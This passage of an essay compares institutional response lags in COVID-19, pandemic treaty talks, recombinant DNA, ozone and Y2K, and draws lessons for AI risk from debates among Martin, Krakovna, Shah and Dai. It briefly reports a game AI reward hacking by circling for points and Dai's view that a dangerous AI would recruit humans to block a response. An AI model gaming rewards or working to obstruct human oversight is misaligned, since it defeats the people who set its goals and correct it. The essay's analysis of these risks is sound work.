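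Fuller, Hakim and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigation Policies and COVID-19–Associated Mortality*, used a fairer starting point, the day each of 37 European countries first averaged 0.02 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people. They compared how strict each country's rules were on that day, using an index from 0 to 100. Britain scored 16.7, the lowest of all. Even Sweden, which became famous for avoiding a lockdown, scored 27.8. Italy scored 69.9 and Germany 68.1.

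In the United States, states made most of the decisions. *Effect of specific non-pharmaceutical intervention policies on SARS-CoV-2 transmission* reports that measures began in early March and peaked in the week ending 11 April, when 88 per cent of states had stay-at-home orders. The peak came almost 12 weeks after the warning.

### Fivefold growth in a week

Pellis and colleagues estimated that confirmed cases in Europe doubled about every three days before governments intervened, ranging from 2.2 to 4.3 days between countries. Hospital admissions in Italy, which depend less on how many people get tested, grew about as fast. At a three-day doubling time, a seven-day delay multiplies infections by 2^(7/3), or about five.

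Most early studies had put the doubling time at five to seven days, partly because they relied on small amounts of data from Wuhan. An official who believed those figures would have expected a week's delay to multiply infections by 2 to 2.6, and would have underestimated the harm of waiting by more than half.

Governments also had to wait to learn whether their measures were working. An infected person took several days to develop symptoms and several more to reach a hospital and get a test result. Pellis and colleagues put the whole delay at nine days or more in most places, enough time for cases to double three times. After Britain asked people with symptoms to isolate on 13 March, daily confirmed cases rose about eightfold in nine days. A government that waited to see whether a mild measure worked before trying a stronger one would therefore fall much further behind. This delay is Friedman's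 third lag, from action to effect, and it adds to the 66 days.

### What an earlier week would have saved

The best-known estimate comes from a model of England's epidemic by Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. They fitted the model to the recorded deaths, hospital admissions and antibody tests in each region, then reran it with different lockdown dates. In the model, locking down a week earlier cut first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600, though the 95 per cent range for the lower figure is wide, from 15,900 to 38,400. Locking down a week later raised deaths to 132,800. The week's delay added far more deaths than the earlier start prevented, as one would expect if infections were growing exponentially.

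*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* used a simpler model, based only on the growth in confirmed cases and the deaths that followed. It also suggested that England could have halved its time in full lockdown, from 69 days to 35, by starting a week earlier. If that is right, an earlier lockdown would have been better for people's freedom as well as their health. Knock and colleagues add that, unless the government had also acted sooner in the autumn, an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave because fewer people would have been immune.

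*Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States* (Pei, Kandula and Shaman, 2020) modelled the epidemic in more than 3,000 counties, using data on infections, deaths and people's movements. The study estimated the virus's rate of spread in each county from 15 March onwards, as people began to stay at home, and then moved the whole sequence of rates a week earlier.

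Fuller and colleagues compared the 37 European countries statistically rather than simulating an epidemic. They allowed for differences in age, wealth, population density, hospital beds and the date the virus took hold. Countries with stricter early rules had fewer deaths by the end of June. Fuller and colleagues then estimated how many more people would have survived if each laxer country had scored 80 on the index at the same point in its epidemic.

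| Study | Place and end date | Assumed change | Deaths avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knock and colleagues | England, 1 July 2020 | Measures one week earlier | About 23,000 |
| *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* | England, 1 June 2020 | Measures one week earlier | About 34,000 |
| Fuller and colleagues | United Kingdom, 30 June 2020 | Strict rules early in the epidemic | About 22,800 |
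| Pei and colleagues | United States, 3 May 2020 | Measures one week earlier | More than 30,000, or about half |

These reductions are smaller than the growth formula implies. If a week's delay multiplied infections and deaths by five, acting a week earlier should have prevented four fifths of the deaths, not half. One likely reason is that the virus kept spreading in English care homes, where more than a quarter of the deaths occurred, after the lockdown had slowed it elsewhere. People had also begun to protect themselves before any order. The formula does fit some other estimates. *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic* reviews a model of China in which measures five days later than the real ones led to 351,874 cases by the end of April, and measures five days earlier led to 40,991. That is almost a ninefold difference over ten days, which corresponds to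 a doubling time of 3.2 days.

### Can anyone know what would have happened?

In November 2025, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry drew wide attention to the figure of 23,000 lives that could have been saved. Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson soon accused the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled fact, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*.

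Britain's statistics regulator, the Office for Statistics Regulation, partly agreed. Its letter of February 2026, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, objected to the Inquiry's statement that modelling had "established" the number. The regulator also found that the Inquiry's summary had wrongly attributed the whole benefit to an earlier lockdown, when the model had moved both the voluntary measures of 16 March and the compulsory lockdown of 23 March a week earlier. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, accepted that the wording was too definitive but defended the overall finding, which he said rested on all the evidence, not one model.

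The correction matters because people may have needed less compulsion than the Inquiry implied. *Comparing the impact on COVID‐19 mortality of self‐imposed behavior change* estimated that Spain, which recorded 23,467 deaths in the first 50 days of its epidemic, would have had 3,487 if the government had locked down two weeks earlier. It estimated 11,430 deaths if people had only changed their behavior voluntarily, also two weeks earlier. So acting early without a full lockdown might have saved more than half of those who died.

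UnHerd (2025) cites a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of others, in which lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by only about 3 per cent. But that analysis compared lockdowns with milder policies, so it gives reason to doubt that compulsion added much, but less reason to doubt the value of introducing all measures a week sooner.

A deeper problem with all such models is that governments and the public react to an epidemic as it unfolds, so changing one date would have changed other decisions too. If Britain had seen fewer deaths in March, people might have been less frightened and gone out more. *Estimating the effect of self-protection on transmission dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 in Germany* urges great caution about exact numbers for this reason. Johns Hopkins' *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, a review of an early version of the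 American study, adds that the study lumped all the measures together and that its results apply mainly to dense cities.

The statistical comparison avoids some of these problems because it uses what countries really did, but countries that acted early may also have had more cautious citizens or better hospitals. The number of deaths that acting a week earlier would have prevented in England is therefore uncertain, perhaps by a factor of two or three. It is much more certain that earlier action, voluntary or compulsory, would have saved thousands of lives.

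### Testing in the United States, South Korea and Taiwan

Widespread testing lets a country detect an epidemic sooner and isolate the infected instead of everyone. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* models a government that adjusts restrictions according to the number of cases it observes. In the model, cutting the delay in case data from 14 days to two reduced total cases by 80 per cent, with slightly milder restrictions on average.

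The United States and South Korea both confirmed their first cases around 20 January. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed its own test and sent kits to state laboratories in early February, but within days many laboratories found the results unreliable. Hospitals and private laboratories could have used their own tests, but an emergency declaration on 4 February required them to get approval from the Food and Drug Administration first. The FDA did not relax this requirement until 29 February. The country could therefore detect few infections for most of the month, and *The impact of long-term non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 epidemic dynamics and control* reports that testing was still limited at the end of April.

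South Korean officials met diagnostics companies on 27 January and promised fast approval for a working test. They approved the first test on 4 February, two weeks before a large outbreak began in the city of Daegu. By mid-March the country had run more than 250,000 tests, far more than the United States, which has over six times as many people.

Taiwan relied more on border checks, contact tracing and quarantine, and less on mass testing. On 31 December, the day of the first public report, its officials began boarding flights from Wuhan to examine passengers. *Early centralized isolation strategy for all confirmed cases of COVID-19* found that in the months after each country's tenth case, cases doubled 14 times in the United States, ten times in Singapore, nine times in Japan and fewer than eight times in Taiwan. By the end of 2020 COVID-19 had killed seven people in Taiwan, about 900 in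 South Korea and roughly 350,000 in the United States.

A common explanation is that South Korea and Taiwan had learned from earlier outbreaks. In 2015 a traveller brought MERS, a deadlier but less contagious coronavirus, to South Korea, where it infected 186 people and killed 38. The government was slow to test and at first refused to name the affected hospitals. Afterwards it changed the law so that officials could approve tests quickly in an emergency and trace contacts through phone and card records. Taiwan set up a central command for epidemics after the SARS outbreak of 2003. Both reforms removed steps that delayed the United States by several weeks in 2020. In both cases, a society survived an early harm and then made structural reforms that shortened a later emergency.

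Experience explains only part of the gap. After SARS killed 44 people in Canada, the country created a national public health agency, but COVID-19 still killed more than 15,000 Canadians in 2020. That was fewer per person than in the United States but many times more than in South Korea. China suffered most from SARS and built a rapid reporting system, yet local officials in Wuhan still reprimanded doctors for sharing warnings. New Zealand had almost no experience of the earlier outbreaks and recorded 25 deaths in 2020, helped by its isolation and the late arrival of the virus. Formal assessments of readiness also predicted outcomes poorly. An international index published in October 2019 had ranked the United States first in the world and Britain second. Experience of the earlier outbreaks seems to have helped most where governments responded by adopting specific legal powers and practising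 using them.

### Were governments quicker the second time?

By the autumn of 2020 governments had tests, data and recent experience of waiting too long, but many waited again. On 21 September Britain's scientific advisers recommended a short "circuit breaker" lockdown for England, but the second national lockdown began 45 days later, on 5 November. The Welsh government received advice on 5 October to tighten restrictions and did so 18 days later. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, an earlier circuit breaker could have shortened England's second lockdown or possibly avoided it. Scotland avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn by quickly imposing strict local measures.

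The Alpha variant, which spread more easily, then drove up cases in late 2020. The Inquiry concluded that such a variant was entirely foreseeable and that all four governments in the United Kingdom failed to act until infections reached a critical level. By then ministers understood how epidemics grow, but they also knew the harm another lockdown would do, and each time they hoped that weaker measures would be enough.

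The British governments did better in 2021. When the Delta variant spread that spring, they postponed the end of restrictions so that more people could be vaccinated first. South Africa reported the Omicron variant to the WHO on 24 November, and Britain restricted travel from southern Africa two days later. But Omicron was already spreading in Britain, and more than 30,000 people there died with COVID-19 between November 2021 and June 2022. The Inquiry judged that the approach in late 2021 would have been disastrous if the vaccines had worked less well or Omicron had been as severe as earlier variants. New variants were by then being recognised very quickly, but much of the improvement in the outcome came from the vaccines and a milder virus.

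### A vaccine in under a year

Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December 2020, 326 days after the virus's genome became public. *The impact of COVID-19 vaccination in the US* dates the first authorised American vaccination to 14 December. The fastest previous vaccine, for mumps in the 1960s, took about four years to develop.

The early publication of the genome helped. David Reddy, who heads the drug industry's international federation, told KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) that this sharing "worked incredibly well". Moderna designed its vaccine within days and gave the first trial dose on 16 March, a week before Britain's lockdown. The remaining months went mainly to testing the vaccines in tens of thousands of people and making enough doses.

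Scientists could design a vaccine in days because they had done much of the work earlier. Both vaccines contain messenger RNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. Researchers had worked on such vaccines since the 1990s, and in 2005 two of them published a way to stop the body from reacting too strongly to the molecule. Others, studying the coronavirus that causes MERS, had found how to hold its spike protein in the shape the immune system needs to recognize. The 326 days came after about three decades of research, most of it done before anyone knew which disease it would be needed for.

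Public money removed much of the remaining delay. A company normally waits for good trial results before it builds production lines, because most experimental vaccines fail. In 2020 governments took on much of that risk. The US government paid for much of Moderna's development and promised Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorised them. Companies could then run trial stages in parallel and start production before they had results. Regulators still required large trials, which finished quickly partly because so many people were catching the disease.

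Even this response was much slower than the virus. More than 66,000 people in England had died of COVID-19 by the day Britain authorised the vaccine. Without restrictions and voluntary caution, the virus would have infected most of the population long before then. The lockdowns therefore had benefits beyond the infections they prevented at the time, because many of the people they protected later received a vaccine. Poorer countries waited longer because rich governments had bought most of the early doses.

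### The Pandemic Agreement

Structural reform took years. The WHO's member states agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a treaty on preventing and handling pandemics, and they adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. The WHO describes the agreement as legally binding, but it does not bind anyone yet because the members left its most contentious part for later.

That part is an annex on sharing pathogens and the resulting benefits. Wealthy countries want laboratories everywhere to upload the genomes of dangerous new pathogens quickly to a database that scientists can easily use, as Chinese scientists did in 2020. Poorer countries want a guarantee that they will receive some of the resulting vaccines and drugs. Some of them propose a closed database whose users would sign WHO contracts that could require companies to supply part of their output cheaply. KBIA reports that both sides accept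 the exchange in principle but have not agreed on the details. Whichever side conceded first would lose its bargaining power.

WHO members missed their original May 2026 deadline for the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that several delegations at the September talks agreed there was no reason to rush, given the stakes. WHO director-general Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus warned the same month that further delays would seriously harm every country in the next pandemic. Another round of talks ended on 13 November without a final text, and members now aim to finish by May 2027, according to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

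Countries cannot begin ratifying the agreement until they adopt the annex (Hindustan Times, *WHO chief seeks early adoption of pathogen access system*), and 60 must ratify it before it takes effect. Counting from January 2020, the recognition lag was 1.9 years, the decision lag was 3.5 years, and the implementation lag was at least 1.5 years by December 2026. The total is at least 6.9 years, compared with 66 days for the British lockdown.

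Smaller reforms went faster. Since 2020 the WHO has helped create a fund to help poorer countries prepare for pandemics, a centre in Berlin that looks for early signs of outbreaks, and a programme in South Africa for sharing messenger RNA technology. Members also amended the International Health Regulations in 2024, and the changes took effect for most countries in September 2025. The United States rejected those amendments and left the WHO in January 2026, so even a finished agreement would not cover one of the largest producers of vaccines. On 25 March 2026, six years after the first lockdown, the UK Government (2026) published its response to the Inquiry's report on political decision-making.

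## Do strong late reactions make up for slow starts?

In early March 2020, few people in Europe thought a full lockdown was feasible. By the end of the month, several governments that had wasted February had ordered whole populations to stay at home. Some writers on existential risk concluded that pessimists focus too much on slow starts and too little on the strong reactions that follow.

### Sleepwalk bias

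The philosopher Stefan Schubert made a general version of this argument four years earlier, in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016). He claimed that people who predict disasters often underestimate how hard others will work to avoid them, as if everyone would sleepwalk into them. His examples include the Y2K bug, forecasts that the world would run out of resources, and Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to avert a revolution.

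Schubert gave two causes. First, it is easier to extend a trend than to work out how people will react to it. Second, people confuse predictions with warnings. The warning "if nobody acts, the dam will fail" can be true even when the dam will almost certainly hold, because somebody will act. But everyone knows somebody will act, so the warning may not motivate anyone, and people who want a response have a reason to predict disaster outright. If they get that response, it makes their prediction false. The sceptic James relied on similar reasoning in his warning paradox.

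The cartoonist Scott Adams had claimed that humanity always finds a way to avoid a slow-moving disaster it can see coming. Schubert explicitly claimed only that sleepwalk bias is one reason to be somewhat less worried, which other reasons could outweigh. He added that people who study existential risk might already have corrected for the bias, or overcorrected, and that optimistic predictions can also be self-defeating if they lead people to relax.

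Commenters replied with examples of disasters that people did sleepwalk into. Diplomats had more than a month to prevent the First World War, and the Titanic's crew had over two and a half hours to fill its lifeboats but left many seats empty. Neither these cases nor Schubert's own examples can settle whether he is right, because he was comparing how often people sleepwalk into disasters with how often forecasters expect them to. One commenter pointed out that testing this would require a representative sample of past warnings, which is hard to assemble.

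Schubert later added five conditions that make sleepwalking more likely: the disaster arrives too fast, it is hard to see coming, voters find it less pressing than their immediate concerns, conflict or free-riding prevents cooperation, and the problem is technically harder than people first thought. He listed advanced AI as a possible example of a disaster that is hard to see coming. AI could plausibly meet the other four conditions too, so anyone who lowers an estimate of AI catastrophe because of sleepwalk bias has to explain why AI doesn't meet these conditions.

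### The Morituri Nolumus Mori effect

Sammy Martin's LessWrong post *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* (June 2020) collects predictions about COVID-19 that had already failed. One was Robin Hanson's remark in March that governments should not have high hopes if they copied only a few surface features of China's policy. Within two months, countries from Germany to New Zealand had suppressed the virus by doing roughly that. Behavioural scientists advising the British government had been nearly certain that people would not obey a strict lockdown, but more people complied than expected. The computer engineer Wei Dai had predicted on 1 March that between 190 and 760 million people would eventually die.

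Martin inferred that governments and individuals have a strong short-term aversion to visible danger, and named this the Morituri Nolumus Mori effect. The phrase comes from a Terry Pratchett novel and means "We who are about to die don't want to". The effect requires no foresight or planning, and it fades when the threat is no longer imminent.

Martin's best evidence is the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. It is called R0 when nobody is yet immune or taking precautions. Infections grow if R is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1. Martin put R0 at 3 to 4 for the original coronavirus. European lockdowns brought R to 0.6 to 0.8. In the United States, which had no coordinated national response, R stayed close to 1 for months.

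Nothing about the virus itself made R likely to settle at 1. Martin's explanation was a control system, similar to a thermostat. When cases rose, people stayed in, and when cases fell, they went out again. This prevents explosive growth, but it doesn't end an epidemic. If a thousand people a day are catching the virus when R settles at 1, about a thousand a day will go on catching it.

Some of the failed predictions are weaker evidence than they seem. Dai assumed that half the world would catch the virus, so his range implies that roughly 5 to 20 per cent of infected people would die. More than half the world has probably caught it since, but the World Health Organization put excess deaths by the end of 2021 at about 15 million. Dai was therefore wrong mainly about how deadly the virus was, not how far it would spread. Martin acknowledged that early data had exaggerated how many patients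 would need hospital care. The late reactions still saved many lives.

### How late is too late?

A late reaction is enough only if the threat is below a certain severity. Martin argued that if COVID-19's R0 had been 1.5 to 2, the measures governments took in March 2020 would have worked perfectly, even though people had been ignoring the threat three weeks earlier. He argued that the same measures would have failed against an R0 of 8.

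The arithmetic supports this. If R0 was 3.5, the middle of Martin's range, a lockdown that reduced R to 0.7 prevented 80 per cent of transmission. The same percentage reduction would lower an R0 of 8 only to 1.6, so infections would keep growing. The table applies the reductions achieved in three places to other viruses, assuming each response would prevent the same share of transmission.

| R0 of the virus | R after the American response | R after a European lockdown | R after Wuhan's lockdown |
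|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 3.5 (roughly the original virus) | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 0.9 |

Delay also does far more damage when R0 is high. If each round of infection takes five days, a government that waits two months allows 12 rounds. Starting from one case, the twelfth round infects about 130 people if R0 is 1.5 and 3.4 million if it is 3.5. If R0 is 8, the virus runs out of people to infect before the twelfth round.

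The Omicron variant provided a rough test of Martin's argument, because some estimates put its R0 at 8 or more. In spring 2022 China contained an outbreak in Shanghai with a harsh lockdown of about two months. By December the virus was spreading in many cities and China had abandoned the policy. Countries with milder measures did not contain Omicron. These outcomes fit the table, although vaccines had made most governments less willing to try to contain the virus.

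Martin imagined a gradual AI takeoff lasting a couple of years. Most people ignore the safety researchers and learn little from several smaller disasters. Then attitudes change suddenly, for no obvious reason, and governments ban or restrict AI development just before the crisis, or possibly just after it is too late. Nobody has measured an equivalent of R0 for AI, so nobody knows which side of the threshold AI is on.

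Thresholds also make it risky to rely on an average response. *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, a post that looks back on the whole pandemic, predicts that humanity will respond to AI with middling competence, because the median outcome is usually what happens. A commenter asked what happens if humanity dies in the median outcome as well as the worst one. A middling lockdown saves lives even if it fails to contain a virus, but a middling response to an AI capable of killing everyone might not save anyone.

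### Would people react as strongly to AI?

A commenter on Martin's post doubted that the effect would carry over to other risks, because isolation protected the person who isolated. The commenter argued that people had stayed at home mostly for selfish reasons, which happened to help everyone else, and that this would also explain why most governments did so little in January and February. An AI company that halts its work gets much less protection, because its rivals may continue. This is the incentive problem Riley described.

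In an interview before the pandemic, which Martin quotes, the philosopher William MacAskill said that the United States should be willing to pay many trillions of dollars to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point, even if it cared only about Americans alive today. For a population of 300 million, that reduction saves three million lives on average. At $10 million per life, close to the figure American agencies use, it is worth $30 trillion. But commenters on a later post, *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), pointed out that $30 billion for pandemic preparedness had been dropped from President Biden's main spending plan, although Congress approved smaller sums. MacAskill's calculation is a good guide to what a rational government would pay, but it doesn't predict actual spending well.

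If power is concentrated, fewer people have to agree before a strong reaction can begin. In *Crises reveal centralisation*, Schubert (2023) argues that people underestimate how concentrated power is, both within and between countries. If so, a few governments might be able to overcome the free-rider problem by ordering every leading AI company to stop at the same time.

A lockdown reduces infections, but a ban on AI training would leave existing models and knowledge in place. One commenter on Martin's post expected researchers to keep finding more efficient algorithms during a ban, which would make the ban useless within several years. A late reaction to AI might therefore gain time without removing the danger.

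Martin also saw signs of the effect in the history of nuclear weapons, where many close calls ended without a war. One objection is that nobody would be alive to record a failure. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on existential risk, replied that if survival were only luck, and a nuclear war at the height of the Cold War would have killed everyone, most histories with many close calls in those years would have no survivors. Survivors should therefore remember few close calls from the years with the most warheads, but the recorded pattern is roughly the opposite, which Sandberg found "weirdly reassuring". His argument is weaker if a nuclear war would have left many survivors. Also, the people who prevented launches during these close calls usually only had to refrain from acting.

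### Krakovna's case against relying on a gradual takeoff

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, drew a gloomier lesson from the same months in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020). She used the AI researcher Paul Christiano's definition, in which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with roughly 3 per cent today, so people would notice something unusual happening.

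Many people consider a gradual takeoff safer because institutions could learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree in time that there was a serious problem. Krakovna argued that COVID-19 offered the same advantages and that most institutions did not use them. They failed to apply the lessons of SARS to a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Western countries had at least a month's warning, but most did not stock up on protective equipment or build enough testing capacity. In March, many people still called the virus "just like the flu", so anyone who acted in time risked looking alarmist.

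She expected the same with AI. People might dismiss each advance as not real AI. Even if every home had a general-purpose robot, some people would point out that their own robot was not trying to take over the world. She concluded that a gradual takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one unless institutions became more competent.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that AI would be easier to handle than the pandemic for three reasons. One was that the pandemic had brought unfamiliar problems, such as a worldwide shortage of masks, while the underlying causes of misalignment would probably stay the same as AI systems became more powerful. Other commenters answered that governments had failed at familiar tasks too, and Shah accepted that this undercut his point.

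His second reason was time. Most institutions had acted within about two months, which was too slow for the virus but would be more than fast enough if they had years to respond to AI. Shah conceded that AI might never produce a clear crisis to speed up decisions. A bigger problem is that two months is how long an emergency response took. If making AI safe requires new laws and international agreements, the better comparison is with the Pandemic Agreement, which was still not in force after almost seven years.

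Shah also argued that people can refuse to deploy a dangerous AI, whereas they can't stop new diseases from appearing and can only limit the damage. Krakovna replied that governments can make pandemics less likely by reducing contact with wild animals and tightening laboratory safety. Shah agreed but said governments could not eliminate the risk. He is probably right that prevention is more feasible with AI, but it would require developers and governments to give up large profits.

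Much of the remaining disagreement was about how broadly people learn from early failures. Shah gave the example of an AI that played a boat-racing game and circled endlessly to collect rewards instead of finishing the race. Developers who learn only to fix that game will be unprepared for more powerful systems, but if they learn how to stop AI systems from pursuing the wrong goal in general, they have solved most of the problem. South Korea's reforms after MERS reflected a fairly broad lesson, but they dealt only with infectious disease, and the next threat was a closely related virus.

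Another commenter thought the pandemic resembled a fast takeoff more than a gradual one, because the virus appeared suddenly. Krakovna replied that the response in early 2020 resembled a takeoff lasting months, while the right comparison for a gradual takeoff was the world's preparations over the preceding decades. In those decades, SARS, bird flu, swine flu and Ebola gave institutions years of warning, and most still prepared badly.

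Dai was more pessimistic than Krakovna. He expected AI risk to become politicized, and thought a dangerous AI would easily find humans to help it block an effective response. He added that political dysfunction is so well known that people would already have applied any easy remedy.

Shah's confidence in institutions was also limited. He said he would defend the claim that, in a gradual takeoff, they would keep the chance of extinction below 80 per cent, and probably below 50 per cent, because people could agree not to build powerful AI if aligning it proved impossible. These figures were not his overall estimate of the risk, which also depended on how hard alignment is. But they suggest that an estimate of 1 per cent needs strong reasons beyond trust in institutions.

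Pessimists' estimates may not depend much on institutions either. Rob Bensinger argues in *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment* (2023) that very high estimates rest on strong claims about AI and only weak claims about society. If so, evidence that people react strongly to danger should lower those estimates only a little.

### Which predictions have held up?

Krakovna reviewed her post in a comment after Omicron appeared. She thought Britain's slow lockdown against the Alpha variant and several countries' belated travel bans against Omicron supported her doubts about how well institutions learn from experience. But she also thought governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus, which gave her some hope that institutions improve with practice, at least when new warnings resemble old ones.

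Another test was gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that make viruses more contagious or more deadly. Scientists have not settled whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory, but even the possibility was a warning. In early 2021, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that considers AI catastrophe likely, told colleagues that a ban on such research would be a practice run for AI. In his 2022 post on warning shots, he judged that they had achieved almost nothing. He argued that governments that could not stop research with only a handful of defenders would never restrain the much richer AI industry.

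According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2021), however, the American government had paused funding for some of these experiments in 2014 because of a controversy over influenza research, without a pandemic to prompt it. It replaced the pause with case-by-case reviews in 2017 and was still funding such work in late 2021. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* reports that President Trump was preparing a crackdown in 2025. In May of that year, he ordered agencies to suspend funding for the riskiest experiments. Soares was therefore too pessimistic about whether a government would act, but the order came more than five years after the pandemic began. It covered only research funded by the American government, and a later president can reverse it.

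Krakovna expected no broad consensus on AI risk until relatively late, and on this point events have gone better than she feared. In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), the AI researcher Matthew Barnett criticized "the assumption of an inattentive humanity". By November 2023 leading scientists had signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, Britain had held an AI safety summit and President Biden had issued an executive order on AI, while AI's economic effects were still tiny. This is good evidence against the claim that nobody would pay attention before a disaster, but weaker evidence that action will last, since President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

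Barnett also gave a 60 to 90 per cent chance that the United States would adopt sensible rules for detecting deception in the most powerful models before 2035. It is too early to score that forecast. He worried more that governments would hastily adopt bad rules than that they would do nothing, and he cited as a precedent a 1998 copyright law that made it illegal to bypass digital locks even for lawful purposes.

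Dai's prediction of politicization looked doubtful in 2023, when one commenter on Barnett's post was surprised at how little partisan fighting there had been. Biden's order then failed to survive a change of party in the White House, which supports Dai to some extent. No one can yet test his more specific claim that a dangerous AI would recruit human defenders. Martin's sudden late ban and Shah's hope that people would agree not to build an AI they could not align are also untested.

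## When have institutions acted in time, and what set those cases apart?

Social media, the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 are a biased sample of how institutions perform, because people remember them because they went badly. Suppose institutions face 100 dangers and deal with 90 of them in time. The ten failures lead to inquiries, lawsuits and books, while most of the successes lead only to a rule that few people notice. Anyone who studied only the inquiries would conclude that institutions always fail.

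Searching for successes creates a bias in the other direction, because the searcher already knows how each case ended. It is also hard to tell whether a disaster that never happened was likely. Four well-documented candidates for timely action are the 1974 pause in genetic engineering, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, the Y2K computer repairs and the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX.

### Recombinant DNA

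Recombinant DNA combines genes from different species. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was working with DNA from a virus that can cause tumours. A colleague warned him that it might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that laboratories often use and that also lives in the human gut. Berg could not be sure his staff were safe, so he put off further experiments.

Other researchers continued, and by the summer of 1973 they had inserted genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, where the genes kept working. At a conference that July, scientists voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, according to *Chronology of Major Events Associated with Formulation of Policy on Recombinant DNA*. July 1973 is a reasonable date for the first credible warning.

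In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. Many objected, but every laboratory observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the work could resume under strict precautions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, then drafted guidelines. Most letter writers called an early version too lax, while others called it too strict, and in December 1975 the committee voted item by item on three competing drafts. The NIH issued the guidelines in July 1976.

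The final guidelines matched the precautions to the danger. The riskiest permitted experiments required airlocks and a shower on leaving the laboratory. Some experiments had to use bacteria so weakened that only one in 100 million would be expected to survive outside. Legislators proposed laws on the research in the 1970s but passed none. NIH could enforce the guidelines without a law because it paid for the vast majority of the work and could withhold its money.

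Within a few years, scientists concluded that the dangers of recombinant DNA research were minimal. The pause is therefore good evidence that people can stop before anyone is hurt, but no evidence that stopping prevented a disaster. Researchers also gave up fairly little by stopping. The general pause lasted seven months, and Genentech, the company that did most to commercialize the technique, was not founded until 1976.

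### The ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), case studies of how governments handled hazards, dates an American ban on CFCs in aerosols to 1977, several years before most of Europe acted. The ban took effect in late 1978.

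International action took much longer. Governments signed a convention in March 1985 that committed them to cooperate but set no limits. Two months later, British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required wealthy countries to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs from July 1989 and halve it within another decade. If recognition ended with the 1985 convention, the recognition lag was 10.7 years, the decision lag 2.5 and the implementation lag 1.8. The total of 15 years is about the same as the British and American lags in protecting children on social media.

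The Montreal Protocol succeeded because the harm grew slowly. NASA scientists later simulated a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3 per cent a year, and two thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. At that rate, production doubles every 23 years, so it grows by a little over half during a 15-year delay. A harm that doubled every 15 months, as Instagram's user numbers did on average, would grow 4,096-fold over the same period.

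The Montreal Protocol's 1987 limits on CFCs would not have been enough by themselves, but the treaty let governments tighten them as the evidence improved. In 1990 they agreed to phase out the main CFCs completely. The response came too late to prevent decades of damage, but early enough that scientists expect Antarctic ozone to recover in about 2066.

### The Y2K repairs

Many older programs stored years as two digits to save memory, so on 1 January 2000 they might have treated the year as 1900. The programmer Bob Bemer warned about this in print in 1971, but few managers cared about a fault almost 30 years away. An article by Peter de Jager in *Computerworld* caught the industry's attention in September 1993, which left organizations 6.3 years to fix their programs.

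They used most of that time badly, and the US president did not appoint a council to coordinate the work until February 1998. Still, banks, utilities and governments repaired or replaced most of their critical systems by the deadline, and there were only scattered failures on New Year's Day. Estimates commonly put the worldwide cost at about $300 billion.

People still disagree about whether the Y2K repairs prevented a disaster. The European Environment Agency mentions Y2K as a possible example of unnecessary precaution. Critics such as the economist John Quiggin point out that Italy, Russia and South Korea started late and spent far less, yet had few serious problems. Many small businesses also did little and came to no harm.

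Defenders of the Y2K repairs reply that countries that started late often relied less on old mainframe computers and could install software that others had already fixed. Testers had also found real faults, and some that they missed did damage. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results for their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Most likely, the repairs to old financial and administrative systems were necessary, but much of the spending on newer equipment was not. Even if the critics are right, Y2K is evidence that millions of organizations can meet a deadline if they believe it is real.

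### The Boeing 737 MAX

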